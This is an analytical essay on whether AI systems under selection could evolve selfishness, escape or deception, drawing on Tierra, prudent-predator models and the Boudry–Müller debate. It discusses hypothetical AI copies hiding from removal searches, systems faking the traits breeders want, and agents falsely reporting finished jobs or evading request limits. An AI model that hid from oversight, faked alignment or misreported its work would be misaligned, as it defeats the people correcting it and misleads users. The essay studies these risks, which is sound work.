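Even strict breeding may not be safe. Farmers have bred animals for thousands of years without losing control of them, because producing more wool or milk does not help a sheep or a cow escape. With AI, the trait breeders most want is cognitive ability, and people need to have more of it than the systems they breed to stay in control. If developers keep selecting for it, they reduce that advantage. Boudry rightly objects that a more capable system will not necessarily want to escape, but if a variant with that tendency arises, it will have a better chance of succeeding.

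Attempts to control AI systems can also select for those that escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In an invented example, a million copies of an AI system are running without permission, and one in a thousand is good at hiding. A search removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the good hiders, which then make up about 5 percent of the survivors. A second search at the same rates raises their share to 71 percent. The two searches have cut a million copies to about 350, but if the survivors multiply again, most of their descendants will be hard to find.

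A less thorough search that caught only 90 percent of the ordinary copies would have raised the share of good hiders to just half a percent. Tighter control therefore selects more strongly for escape unless it is perfect, so the three researchers want humans to have complete control over AI copying.

### What happened in Tierra

The best-known example of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a program by the biologist Thomas Ray. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) distinguished breeding from open evolution in much the same way. In most simulations of evolution, he wrote, the software selects and copies according to criteria the designer built in. He wanted programs that copied themselves and so could find their own ways to succeed, and he predicted that they would "discover means of mutual exploitation".

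Tierra is a simulated computer with a block of memory, usually about 60,000 bytes, which Ray called the soup. He put in a single program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Each program in the soup has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns running for a short time. Occasional copying errors produce new variants. When the memory is full, Tierra deletes programs, generally starting with the oldest and those that make the most mistakes. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, programs were selected only for copying themselves quickly.

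One result was greater efficiency. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that the smallest self-copying program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as its ancestor. A shorter program is thriftier because it needs less memory and less time to make each copy.

The other result was parasites, programs that had lost almost half of their code, including the part that does the copying, and ran a neighbour's copying code instead (Ray 1996, *parasites*). With less code to copy, they multiplied almost twice as fast as their hosts. In the terms used earlier, the host's copying code is a public good, since a parasite can run it without using it up, and the parasite is a cheater that has stopped providing its own. The two compete for memory, because each new parasite takes up space that a host could have used.

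The parasites did not take over permanently. A parasite needs a nearby host to reproduce, so reproduction becomes harder as parasites displace hosts. In one contest shown in a series of pictures by Ray, hosts of 80 instructions dominate the soup at first. Parasites of 45 instructions then multiply until the hosts are rare. By then, a few hosts of 79 instructions have appeared that the parasites cannot exploit, and these spread until the parasites are nearly extinct. In other cases, parasites evolved that could overcome the hosts' immunity.

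Some hosts went further and exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran the code of one of these "hyper-parasites", the hyper-parasite took control of the parasite's processor. Ray (1996), in *hyper-parasites*, describes how a hyper-parasite could use both processors to produce two offspring at once, and how it could quickly eliminate the parasites.

In a text on the website of the arts festival Ars Electronica, Ray reports that hyper-parasites came to dominate the soup once the parasites had gone, which left a population of close relatives. As one would expect from kin selection, programs then evolved that could reproduce only in clusters, with neighbours passing control of the copying process to one another. But new cheaters soon settled between the cooperating programs, seized control as it passed from one to the next and had themselves copied instead.

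Tierra supports the claim that cheating evolves easily where nobody controls copying, and that cooperation among relatives does not end it. It also shows that cheating provokes defences. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* notes that other artificial ecosystems produce similar kinds of interaction, so these results are unlikely to be peculiar to Ray's design. It is less certain that they apply to AI, because today's agents spread mostly because users and developers choose them, whereas Tierra's programs had no users.

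Other experiments show that the balance between cheaters and their hosts can vary. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* reports 50 runs in Avida, a later system of the same kind, in which parasites were set to take 80 percent of an infected host's processor time. The parasites died out in 12 runs and persisted in the rest, although the population was well mixed and hosts had no refuge from them.

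Exploitation can also wipe out a whole population, including the exploiters. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, studied programs modelled on the self-copying molecules that may have preceded cells. Short parasites appeared almost at once. In models of this type, parasites drive everything extinct unless compartments or patterns in space keep some replicators away from them. Parasites are probably more dangerous here than in Tierra because these replicators copy one another, so one that is busy copying a parasite cannot copy anything else. A parasite in Tierra has its own processor. The replicators did evolve a defence, copying more slowly, which reduced the advantage of being short.

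### Selfishness does not always ruin what is shared

Tierra and Avida cannot show whether selfish programs would destroy a shared resource, because overuse cannot destroy the resources in either system. Tierra allocates new processor time every round, and its memory stays the same size however crowded it gets. In the Avida experiments, new resources flowed in at a constant rate. Programs in both systems can crowd one another out, but they cannot leave less for the next generation the way overfishing does.

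Even a selfish user may have good reason to spare a resource. In the common-pool game of Willis and colleagues, a player with the full stock of 16 units to itself would get 16 units by taking everything in the first round, which would effectively end the game. If it took half each round, the stock would grow back, and the player would have 160 units after twenty rounds, so a player that cared only about its own total would hold back. Overuse benefits a player only when others might take what it leaves.

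The argument from selfishness to collapse therefore needs two more premises. Overuse must be able to reduce the resource permanently, and heavy users must be able to gain on restrained ones before the damage stops them. Both hold in the four-player game. A single heavy user does better than its neighbours, so anyone who copies the most successful player will copy the heavy user, and a second heavy user is enough to ruin the stock.

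People could also lose out without any collapse. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that AI systems that copy themselves efficiently will sooner or later divert resources that humans need to survive. Such systems might leave too little electricity for everyone else without ever overloading the power grid.

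## The view that competition in separate groups can reward restraint

Hendrycks expects selfish systems to win because they have more ways of getting ahead. When systems share a resource, selfishness wins only as long as others bear much of the damage. If a greedy animal shares its food mainly with its own descendants, those descendants go hungry, and a more restrained family on better-stocked ground may outlast them. Ecologists study this possibility as prudent predation. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg (2022), in *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, call a predator prudent if it eats enough to sustain its population but not so much that it endangers its own food supply. Several models have shown that such predators can evolve, though usually only where greedy predators cannot easily move on to food that others have spared.

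### Slobodkin's prudent predators

The American ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin suggested around 1960 that predators have evolved to manage their prey prudently. He had noticed that energy passes from prey to predators in the wild with an efficiency close to the highest that experimenters could achieve by harvesting grazing animals in the laboratory.

John Maynard Smith and Montgomery Slatkin objected in 1973 that this idea led to "the necessity for supposing the evolution of prudence by group selection", which they thought unlikely. Slobodkin replied in 1974 that the idea did not need group selection. Killing an animal past breeding age deprives the prey population of almost no future offspring, whereas killing a young female deprives it of many. If selection makes prey best at escaping while most of their breeding is still ahead of them, predators will mainly catch the others and do the population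 little harm, however hungry they are.

A predator of this kind is saving effort rather than showing restraint, since it gains nothing by chasing the prey that are hardest to catch. The argument is also incomplete because, according to Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg, models that distinguish between life stages reduce the problem of overexploitation without eliminating it. A predator that became better at catching breeding animals would still have more offspring than its neighbours.

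Slobodkin's question remained, because predators and prey coexist in simple models only within narrow limits. Predators starve if their attack rate is too low, and if it is too high, the two populations rise and fall in cycles. For predators that spend a tenth of their time handling prey instead of searching for it, the standard model gives cycles once the attack rate is 11 times the minimum for survival. As the attack rate rises further, the low points of the prey population fall exponentially, and soon the prey die out and the predators follow. Predators hunt and prey escape in so many ways that one would expect attack rates to vary far more than this. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg find it implausible that so many predators have attack rates in the safe range by chance.

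### Gilpin's predators that eat themselves out

In *Group Selection in Predator-Prey Communities* (1975), the ecologist Michael Gilpin used these cycles to answer the objection that groups die out too slowly to stop cheaters. In his model, predators live in many separate patches, each with its own prey. Greedy predators have a small advantage within a patch, so they become more common. Once there are enough of them, the predators in that patch eat nearly all the prey and starve, and migrants from other patches can later settle the empty patch.

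The damage to a patch is not proportional to the number of greedy predators in it. Adding a few may make little difference, and adding a few more may destroy the patch. The book's description on the bookselling site AbeBooks concludes that group selection can therefore be "rapid and powerful". A single crash can remove a greedy patch, so selection against greed does not have to take hundreds of generations.

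Restraint still survives only if greedy predators ruin a patch before too many of them leave it. An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences reports simulations of group selection in which altruism survived only under very narrow conditions. Doubling the group size to 50, or raising the fitness penalty for altruism to 6 percent, let selfishness take over completely. With a penalty above 10 percent, altruism could survive only in groups of about five. Yudkowsky doubts that foxes restraining their breeding would meet such conditions, and adds that predator-prey systems crash all the time. Gilpin's model depends on such crashes, so they don't count against it, but the simulations do show how much the outcome depends on group size and the fitness penalty.

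### Two groups and the Price equation

An invented example shows how restraint can become less common within every group and still become more common overall. Two groups have 100 members each. In group A, 80 percent are restrained, and in group B, 20 percent. A restrained member leaves 1 + 2*p* copies of itself, where *p* is the restrained share of its group, because restraint leaves more food for everyone. A greedy member leaves 1.2 times as many copies as a restrained member of the same group.

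| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained members at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Copies per restrained member | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.36 |
| Copies per greedy member | 3.12 | 1.68 | 1.97 |
| Restrained copies | 208 | 28 | 236 |
| Greedy copies | 62.4 | 134.4 | 196.8 |
| Restrained share afterwards | 76.9% | 17.2% | 54.5% |

The restrained share falls within each group but rises from 50 to 54.5 percent overall, because group A, which has more of the restrained members, contributes about 270 copies to the next generation and group B only 162.

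George Price, an American who worked on evolutionary theory in London, published an equation in the early 1970s that separates the two effects:

*w*Δ*P* = Cov(*W*, *p*) + E(*W*Δ*p*)

Here *P* is the restrained share of the whole population, and Δ is the change over one generation. *W* is the average number of copies that a member of a group leaves, and *w* is the average of *W* over all groups, weighted by their size. The covariance, Cov, is positive if groups with a larger restrained share tend to leave more copies per member. E is the average over groups, again weighted by size, so the last term combines the changes in the restrained share within each group.

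In the example, *W* is 2.704 in group A and 1.624 in group B, and *w* is 2.164. Each group's restrained share differs from the average by 0.3, and its output differs by 0.54, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.54 = 0.162. The term for selection within the groups is −0.064. Dividing both numbers by 2.164 shows that selection between groups raises the restrained share by 7.5 percentage points, while selection within them lowers it by 3 points.

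If both groups start at 50 percent, they produce equally many copies and the covariance is zero. A restrained member then leaves 2 copies and a greedy one 2.4, so the restrained share falls to 45.5 percent. The benefits of restraint and the overall number of restrained members are the same as before, but the members are distributed differently between the groups. With two equal groups and an even mix overall, the restrained share rises only if the groups start further apart than about 71 and 29 percent.

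The equation is a form of bookkeeping that holds for any population, so it cannot show that real groups differ enough to reward restraint. Wade (1985) points out that the equation completely describes selection within a generation, but that predicting the next generation also requires a rule of inheritance. The example assumes the simplest rule, that every copy is exactly like its parent.

### Why the gain fades

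The restrained members' success does not last if the two groups keep growing by the same rule. Their overall share peaks at about 60 percent after three generations, then drops below half in the eighth and below 10 percent by the twentieth.

Group A makes up about 90 percent of the population by the fourth generation, so hardly any competition between groups remains. Meanwhile, greedy members keep gaining inside group A. For selection to keep favouring restraint, new differences between groups must arise, which can happen in two main ways.

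One way is for members to leave and form new groups. In *A Theory of Group Selection*, David Sloan Wilson (1976) noted that many organisms feed, compete and meet predators in areas smaller than their breeding population covers, and then disperse. He showed with a simple model that this pattern can favour altruistic traits. In the example, suppose that after one generation the population forms two new groups of equal size, with restrained shares 30 points above and below the new average of 54.5 percent. The restrained share of the whole population then rises again, to 58.8 percent.

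Chance alone would rarely produce such different groups. If a hundred individuals come together at random from an even mix, their restrained share will usually be within ten points of 50 percent, and restraint needs a difference of more than 21 points. Random groups of five would vary enough, with a restrained member leaving 2.2 copies on average and a greedy one 2.16. But each member is a fifth of such a group, so it gets back enough of the benefit of its own restraint to be better off, which makes this another case of thrift. Costly restraint therefore needs groups that form less randomly or, like the haystacks, last for several generations.

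The other way is for groups to replace one another. In Gilpin's model, greedy groups die out and colonists settle their patches. If most of the colonists come from restrained groups, each failure makes room for another restrained group, and the process can continue as long as new greedy groups keep failing.

### A greedy strain on a grid

Fixed borders between patches simplify the mathematics, but groups can form without them. Maynard Smith thought that restraint could not evolve without separate groups. In later models, such groups form by themselves among predators and prey that live on a grid with no borders.

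*Eco-Evolutionary Feedback in Host-Pathogen Spatial Dynamics* (Stacey, Gros and Bar-Yam, 2011) describes a version in which each cell of the grid is empty, contains prey or contains a predator. The same model can describe a disease, with healthy and infected hosts instead of prey and predators. Three things can happen in each step.

1. Prey spread into each neighbouring empty cell with a probability of 0.1.
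2. A predator spreads into each neighbouring cell that contains prey, and replaces them, with a probability that measures its greed. Its offspring inherit this probability, sometimes with a small change.
3. A predator dies with a probability of 0.2 and leaves its cell empty.

At these rates, a predator lives for five steps on average, but an empty cell next to a single cell of prey stays empty for ten. A predator that has eaten all the prey around it will probably die before any comes back.

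When greed can evolve, its average settles at about 0.33, whether the first predators are greedier or more restrained. If every predator is equally likely to meet any prey, greed instead evolves towards 1, its maximum. *The evolution of imperfect prudence* (Jackson, 2012) describes the same problem in diseases, where pathogens that exploit their hosts more heavily outcompete prudent ones in a well-mixed population.

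Stacey and colleagues then released greedy mutants, with a value of 0.45, among predators with a value of 0.33. A mutant spreads faster through the prey around it, and for tens of generations its line is more likely to survive than a native one. But the mutants deplete the prey that their descendants need. When those descendants reach the edge of their patch of prey, they cannot cross the empty cells in time and begin to die out. After about 74 generations, the mutant line is less likely to have survived than a native one, and none of the invasions succeeded.

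Rauch, Sayama and Bar-Yam (2002) found a longer delay in *Relationship between Measures of Fitness and Time Scale in Evolution*, using almost the same rules with different rates. Their greedy strains grew for about 30 generations before starting to decline and took about 200 to fall behind the more restrained type, so selection would appear to favour greed if offspring were counted for only ten generations.

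To check that distance was responsible, Stacey and colleagues swapped isolated greedy predators with isolated native ones that had the same number of prey and empty cells around them. A swap gave the greedy predator no extra food at first, but moved it away from the area its ancestors had depleted. With swapping, 1,425 of 10,000 invasions succeeded. On a random network, where each site has four permanent neighbours but is only a few links from any other site, 2,233 of 10,000 invasions by greedy mutants succeeded without any swapping. Permanent neighbours are therefore not enough to protect restraint if greedy types can reach fresh prey through a few links.

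Heavy exploitation is riskier for the exploiter in small patches, as *Mean Field Approximation to a Spatial Host-Pathogen Model* (2013) illustrates for diseases. A more infectious strain causes a larger outbreak and then comes closer to extinction, because it has used up more hosts. In one calculation, a strain with an infection probability of 0.7 survived in patches of more than about 780 sites, while a mutant with a probability of 0.75 needed about 890. In a patch between these two sizes, the mutant can outcompete the original strain at first and then die out.

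### Where nearness does not help

Lion and Boots (2010) show in *Are parasites "prudent" in space?* that local competition does not always reward restraint. They assume that a parasite that exploits its host more heavily spreads faster but loses the host sooner, because the host recovers or dies. In a well-mixed population, selection favours an intermediate level of exploitation. They ask whether parasites evolve to exploit their hosts less than this when they infect mainly neighbouring hosts.

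In their basic model, every site has a living host, and a host that recovers can catch the disease again immediately. Parasites that infect locally evolve the same level of exploitation as those in a well-mixed population, because two effects cancel out. A parasite that spreads faster leaves fewer healthy hosts for its relatives next door, but faster recovery returns hosts to the healthy pool.

Parasites evolve prudence if infected hosts die and leave empty sites, which the offspring of neighbouring hosts then refill. This effect disappears if hosts breed so fast that hardly any site stays empty. Prudence also evolves if hosts stay immune for a long time after they recover, but not if immunity soon wears off. In both cases, after a parasite has used a host, its relatives can't infect a host at that site for some time.

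A server recovers as soon as the load drops, so it is more like the basic model than like a grid of slowly recovering prey. Restrained agents might therefore gain less from sharing servers only with their own kind than the predator models suggest, unless overuse has lasting effects, such as a ban.

With empty sites and the usual form of the trade-off, Lion and Boots find that parasites evolve to be most harmful when some infections are local and others are distant. Over a wide range of such mixtures, they become more harmful than in a well-mixed population. This isn't obvious from the formula, but numerical calculations and simulations both confirm it. So one cannot assume that every step towards separate groups brings more restraint.

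### Restraint without violent cycles

Another weakness of models with one predator and one prey is that they produce local booms and crashes that ecologists seldom see in nature. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg think these are rare because most predators eat several species. In their model, an aggressive predator spreads quickly and drives its best prey out of the area. It survives by switching to less suitable prey, but is now vulnerable. It disappears when a competitor arrives or the food web changes in some other way, which may be long after the best prey has gone.

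The simulation follows one area that species from elsewhere keep trying to settle. It starts with 10 predator and 20 prey species and later averages about 147 and 260. Predators that do well send out more colonists, which inherit roughly the same attack rate. Aggressive predators establish themselves more easily but die out sooner. Average attack rates settle at the same moderate level even when the starting values differ by a factor of 100, and this does not require violent population cycles. Cheaters that displace prudent members of their own species while settling an area do not fundamentally change the result.

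The model also relies on the assumption that mutations usually make predators worse at hunting. Only about a fifth of them raise the attack rate. Without this bias, attack rates would evolve so high that prey species became scarce and all the predators eventually died out. The assumption is reasonable for animals, since most random changes to a working body do harm. It is much less reasonable for AI agents, because developers deliberately change them to make them more effective. The food-web model is therefore a weaker reason to expect restraint from AI than from animals.

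Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg look for evidence in the history of invasive species, which often arrive with attack rates too high for their new surroundings. Ecologists tracked introduced populations of North American signal crayfish in 44 Swedish lakes over 40 years. Most populations grew quickly and then levelled off, but 41 percent of them later collapsed, on average after 10.8 years, and did not recover. The ecologists dismissed predatory eels and crayfish plague as causes and suggested that the crayfish had overexploited their food. In New Zealand, Argentine ants had disappeared from 40 percent of 150 sites they once occupied, and other ants then recovered.

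These cases fit the predicted delay between damage and collapse, but other causes are hard to exclude. For example, lionfish in the northern Gulf of Mexico declined by more than three quarters between 2017 and 2019, but a skin disease may have contributed. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg chose their four main examples to illustrate the theory, and say that a careful review would have to establish how common the pattern is. Even if greedy invaders commonly fail, that does not prove that native predators are restrained because their greedier relatives failed in the same way.

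Evidence about native species is less direct. Small animals that feed on plankton in the sea live with little more food than they need to survive, and by some measurements with less. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg call this manifest prudence, since a greedier animal could survive on much less food. In fresh water, where food is more plentiful, water fleas filter about ten times more slowly for their weight than similar animals in the sea. The theory predicts this difference, but water fleas may also filter slowly because better feeding equipment gains an animal little when food is plentiful.

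### Group selection or kin selection?

Many biologists describe the same results without referring to selection between groups. In the two-group example, the average restrained member belongs to a group that is 68 percent restrained, while the average greedy member belongs to one that is 32 percent restrained. The average restrained member therefore leaves 1 + 2 × 0.68 = 2.36 copies, and the average greedy member leaves 1.2 × (1 + 2 × 0.32), or about 1.97. These numbers appear in the last column of the table and give the same overall restrained share of 54.5 percent.

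The difference between 68 and 32 percent, or 0.36, is known as relatedness in kin selection theory. It measures how much more likely restrained individuals are than greedy ones to have restrained companions. When restrained and greedy individuals start in equal numbers, restraint spreads in this example if relatedness is above about 0.18, which is between the values for first cousins (0.125) and half-siblings (0.25). This is equivalent to requiring the two groups to be further apart than 71 and 29 percent.

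Restraint evolves on the grid for a similar reason. Offspring stay close to their parents, so a predator's restraint or greed mostly affects how much food its own relatives have.

Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg regard kin and group selection as two mathematical methods rather than two processes, and report that they give exactly the same result wherever both can be used. If so, Maynard Smith's objection to prudent predators is much weaker. Biologists who accept that animals hold back for the sake of relatives cannot reject prudence just because it is called group selection, though they can still ask whether relatedness is high enough to favour it.

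The choice between the methods is partly practical. Lion and Boots prefer kin selection because their parasites do not live in fixed groups, which would make an analysis by groups unwieldy. They add that researchers could in principle measure relatedness by identifying the strains in neighbouring hosts. Counting groups seems more natural for Gilpin's patches, which die out and refill as units.

Some philosophers think the choice between the two methods is more than a matter of convenience. Mayo and Gilinsky (1987) argue that one type of model only shows how a group's properties affect the success of its members, but that another type, if properly framed, identifies a causal process among groups that cannot be reduced to individual selection. Someone could accept this and still expect the same numbers from both methods, since two descriptions can predict the same frequency for a trait while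 giving different causes for it.

Goodnight, Rauch and colleagues (2008) argue in *Evolution in spatial predator-prey models and the "prudent predator"* that neither kin nor group selection can explain what limits exploitation on the grid, and that biologists should also study how organisms inherit the environment their ancestors left behind. They are right that the number of offspring in one generation is a misleading measure of success there. But Lion and Boots reply that a kin selection analysis can explain, without any new mechanism, why parasites evolve to be less harmful in such populations. Overexploitation harms relatives partly by leaving them a depleted neighbourhood.

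Predictions can still differ when researchers simplify the calculations. Lion and Boots consider only pairs of neighbouring sites and assume that mutations have small effects. Their approximation predicts that transmission will rise to its maximum if faster transmission has no other drawback for the parasite. This happens on a random network, but on a square grid transmission stops rising at a lower level because the most infectious strains wipe out whole clusters of hosts and die out with them. Pairs of sites are too small to capture this effect. Lion and Boots suggest instead dividing the grid into patches whose size would have to change with the parasite's behaviour, which researchers could then analyse by either method.

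## The view that the outcome depends on who controls copying

People usually decide which AI systems to copy, whereas nobody decides which predators reproduce on a simulated grid. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that this difference matters because, as long as people control the copying, AI will acquire the traits those people want, which could well include obedience. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems left to copy themselves and compete would probably become selfish and dangerous.

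### More and less Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions. But they object that dog breeding meets them too, so the conditions alone don't determine whether selection will produce selfish systems. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes natural selection in this broad sense, but predicts traits that are typical only of blind selection, where nobody chooses what counts as success.

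They describe the difference using a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. He treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree and places populations in an imaginary space whose dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy themselves and how far their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Most wild animals are clear cases of Darwinian evolution, while most computer viruses are marginal because they copy themselves but do not vary.

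Boudry and Friederich expect AI to differ from wild animals in at least four ways.

| | Animals in the wild | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rival products |
| Selection | Blind | By developers, customers and regulators |

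Boudry and Friederich consider the last difference the most important. Even if variants arose at random, an intelligent selector could decide which of them to keep. Hendrycks, like Godfrey-Smith, had set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection can occur either way, but they think the distinction determines which traits result.

The other differences do not clearly favour either side. For example, when companies borrow from one another, lines of descent mix, and Boudry and Friederich conclude that this weakens natural selection somewhat. But borrowing can spread exploitation. If one company finds a way around websites' request limits, its rivals can copy the trick without copying anything else about its crawler.

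### AI as a domesticated species

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems have so far been domesticated, because developers decide which ones to build, approve and release.

Dogs show that domestication can produce animals that are far from selfish. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and they often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Aggression is heritable and affects how many offspring a dog leaves, so this breeding is natural selection by Lewontin's definition, but it selects against the traits that Hendrycks fears.

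Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Their argument therefore implies only that AI will suit whoever breeds it, not that it will be safe for others.

Some biologists dispute the definition of domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, write that domestic species have arisen through other interactions as well as human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. This weakens the historical comparison, because some animals may have become tame without anyone planning it. It weakens the main argument less, because that argument rests only on the premise that people who control copying can choose what to copy.

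An intelligent AI might work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, systems would have to gradually become more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and selecting against it. But selection always needs some initial variation, and it is not circular to suppose that training occasionally produces a deceptive system. Whether such systems would spread depends on how often people catch them.

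Breeding AI for obedience may also cause harm. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that nothing in AI's development would give it a desire to dominate. The paper argues that the greater danger is people selecting AI to please them, because a chatbot that always agrees can reinforce a user's delusions.

### What customers select for

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether competition between companies could breed selfish AI even if nobody wanted it. They point out that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and an airline with a bad record may go out of business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and led to costly settlements that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now one of the safest energy sources by deaths per unit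 of energy, although early critics predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two reasons why AI could be harder to make safe. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, whereas a general-purpose AI could cause harm in too many ways to list. AI systems are also opaque, even to the people who build them. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics. The breeders' ignorance did not make selection blind, though they made mistakes and some of their potatoes were poisonous.

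Air travel is a favourable comparison because passengers are on the plane and so have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. But someone who uses an AI agent to collect data from a website suffers very little if the site slows down for everybody else. So customers may demand safety for themselves without demanding restraint towards others. Without regulation or liability, the market could therefore make AI safer for its users while making it more exploitative of shared resources.

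### Many breeders with different tastes

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry challenged the comparison with domestication in their 2026 paper on evolvable AI in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Boudry replied in a commentary in the same journal and published a longer version on his blog. Their distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios closely resembles Boudry's between domesticated and feral AI, so they disagree mainly about which category present systems fall into and how long people can keep control.

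One objection concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Because so many people do so, the three researchers think the models' evolution "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs, often without any plan, and their different preferences produced very different breeds. In his view, a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction.

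Breeders' differing aims are a good reason to expect AI systems with varied purposes, but a weaker reason to expect varied methods. Dog breeders produced both poodles and greyhounds because they wanted different dogs. People who breed agents for shopping, programming and medical research also want different things, but all of them may prefer an agent that finishes sooner. If calling online services more aggressively makes an agent faster, all three groups will select for aggressive calling.

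Müller and colleagues also object that a company's choices can be undone later, when platforms select AI systems for engagement or criminals select them for the ability to attack. Boudry accepts that this may do great harm, but he blames the people involved. Tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes to make money, and nobody needs to say that the cigarettes evolved to exploit smokers. Similarly, saying that people breed poodles because they like fluffy dogs is simpler than saying that the poodles' genes manipulate them into it.

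He is right that such language adds little when breeders know what they are selecting for, but it is more useful when they don't. A platform that promotes whatever keeps people online may favour a chatbot that makes its users anxious, even if nobody at the company intends or notices it. Darwin called this kind of breeding "unconscious selection" and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. The company could change its criteria once it noticed, which would be impossible in an ecosystem scenario, but it might not want to if anxious users were profitable.

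### Usefulness, control and hidden faults

Müller and colleagues repeat their warning about breeding for cognitive ability in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) and add that usefulness trades off against controllability. Boudry points to chess programs, which have long been far better than any human player and are no harder to control than before. He thinks a desire for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

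A chess program, however, can only choose moves, whereas people want AI agents to act for them in the outside world, often without supervision. Suppose one agent asks for permission before each purchase and another does not. The second saves its user time, so many users will choose it, and people will have less control over purchases even though neither agent wants to escape. Chess programs support Boudry's claim that intelligence does not bring a drive for power, but they do not show that people will keep control of useful agents.

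Müller and colleagues also argue that breeders will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders of animals and plants had the same problem until modern genetics. He accepts that judging by behaviour carries some risk.

The risk is greater for software because people can copy it widely. A dog breeder who misses a dangerous trait in a puppy has at first produced only one dangerous dog. But suppose a new agent does something harmful in one task out of 100,000. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a million people then give the agent one task a day each, the fault will appear about ten times a day.

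In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, who study finance and evolution at MIT, model AI agents that produce variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. They show mathematically that if the test rewards the wrong behaviour, trying more variants makes the agents settle on that behaviour faster, even as their measured performance improves. Selection by real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but this may take a long time.

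The two sides also disagree about whether AI deception is related to selection. Müller and colleagues think deception could give AI systems power over people and eventually help them copy themselves, whether it came from evolution or training. Boudry replies that a language model only appears to deceive, because it imitates the people who wrote its training text. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if it fools a bird, but a model's future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone.

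This seems wrong for agents whose users decide whether to keep them. If an agent falsely reports that it has finished a job, and its user believes it and recommends the same setup to others, the deception has helped that setup spread, whether or not the agent intended this. Boudry's better point is that developers retrain models after they discover such behaviour, so the advantage lasts only until someone finds out.

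### How close is uncontrolled copying?

According to Müller and colleagues, AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation, which is not yet evolution but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They argue that when the possible harm includes the collapse of human society, governments should act on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this kind of precaution ignores the harm done by giving up a technology, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution.

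Their practical conclusions differ less than their arguments do. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but he thinks it plausible that some will eventually get loose anyway, by accident or through deliberate release. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones. Müller and colleagues fear that people might lose such a contest.

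Rana and Singh propose a way to judge how close a system is to evolving. They would check for five things:

- whether it can create new instances of itself without human help;
- whether its prompts, memories or tools persist and pass to later versions;
- whether these can change, for example because the system rewrites them;
- whether something selects among the versions, such as user engagement or success in avoiding detection;
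- whether it has access to the outside world, for instance through a browser or rented computers.

An ordinary commercial agent could meet the last four conditions while people still did all the copying. It would then be under selection but domesticated. Rana and Singh also want developers to record the ancestry of prompts, memories and tools. Unlike server logs, such records could help show whether exploitative crawlers displaced restrained ones.

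### When AI systems design their successors

Boudry and Friederich distinguish people who design new variants from people who choose among them. AI systems increasingly do some of the designing. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, coding agents modify their own code, and those that do well on programming tests produce more variants. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the tests.

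Kenneth Harris of University College London models this division of labour in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Each AI program proposes its successors, and people decide how much computing power to give them. The possible programs form an endlessly branching tree, so evolution never returns to an earlier program. If *y*ₘ(*t*) is the amount of program *m* in generation *t*, the amount of program *n* in the next generation is

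*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*)

Here *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m* proposes program *n* as its successor. The fitness of *m*, *f*ₘ, is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants. People control *f* but not *Q*, which depends on how the programs work.

Control over fitness does not guarantee that fitness will rise. If every program proposes only one successor, and each successor is worse than its parent, average fitness can fall towards zero however well people judge the programs, because they have nothing better to choose. Fisher's theorem in biology rules out a fall in average fitness when there is no mutation, but it does not apply to programs that may differ completely from their parents.

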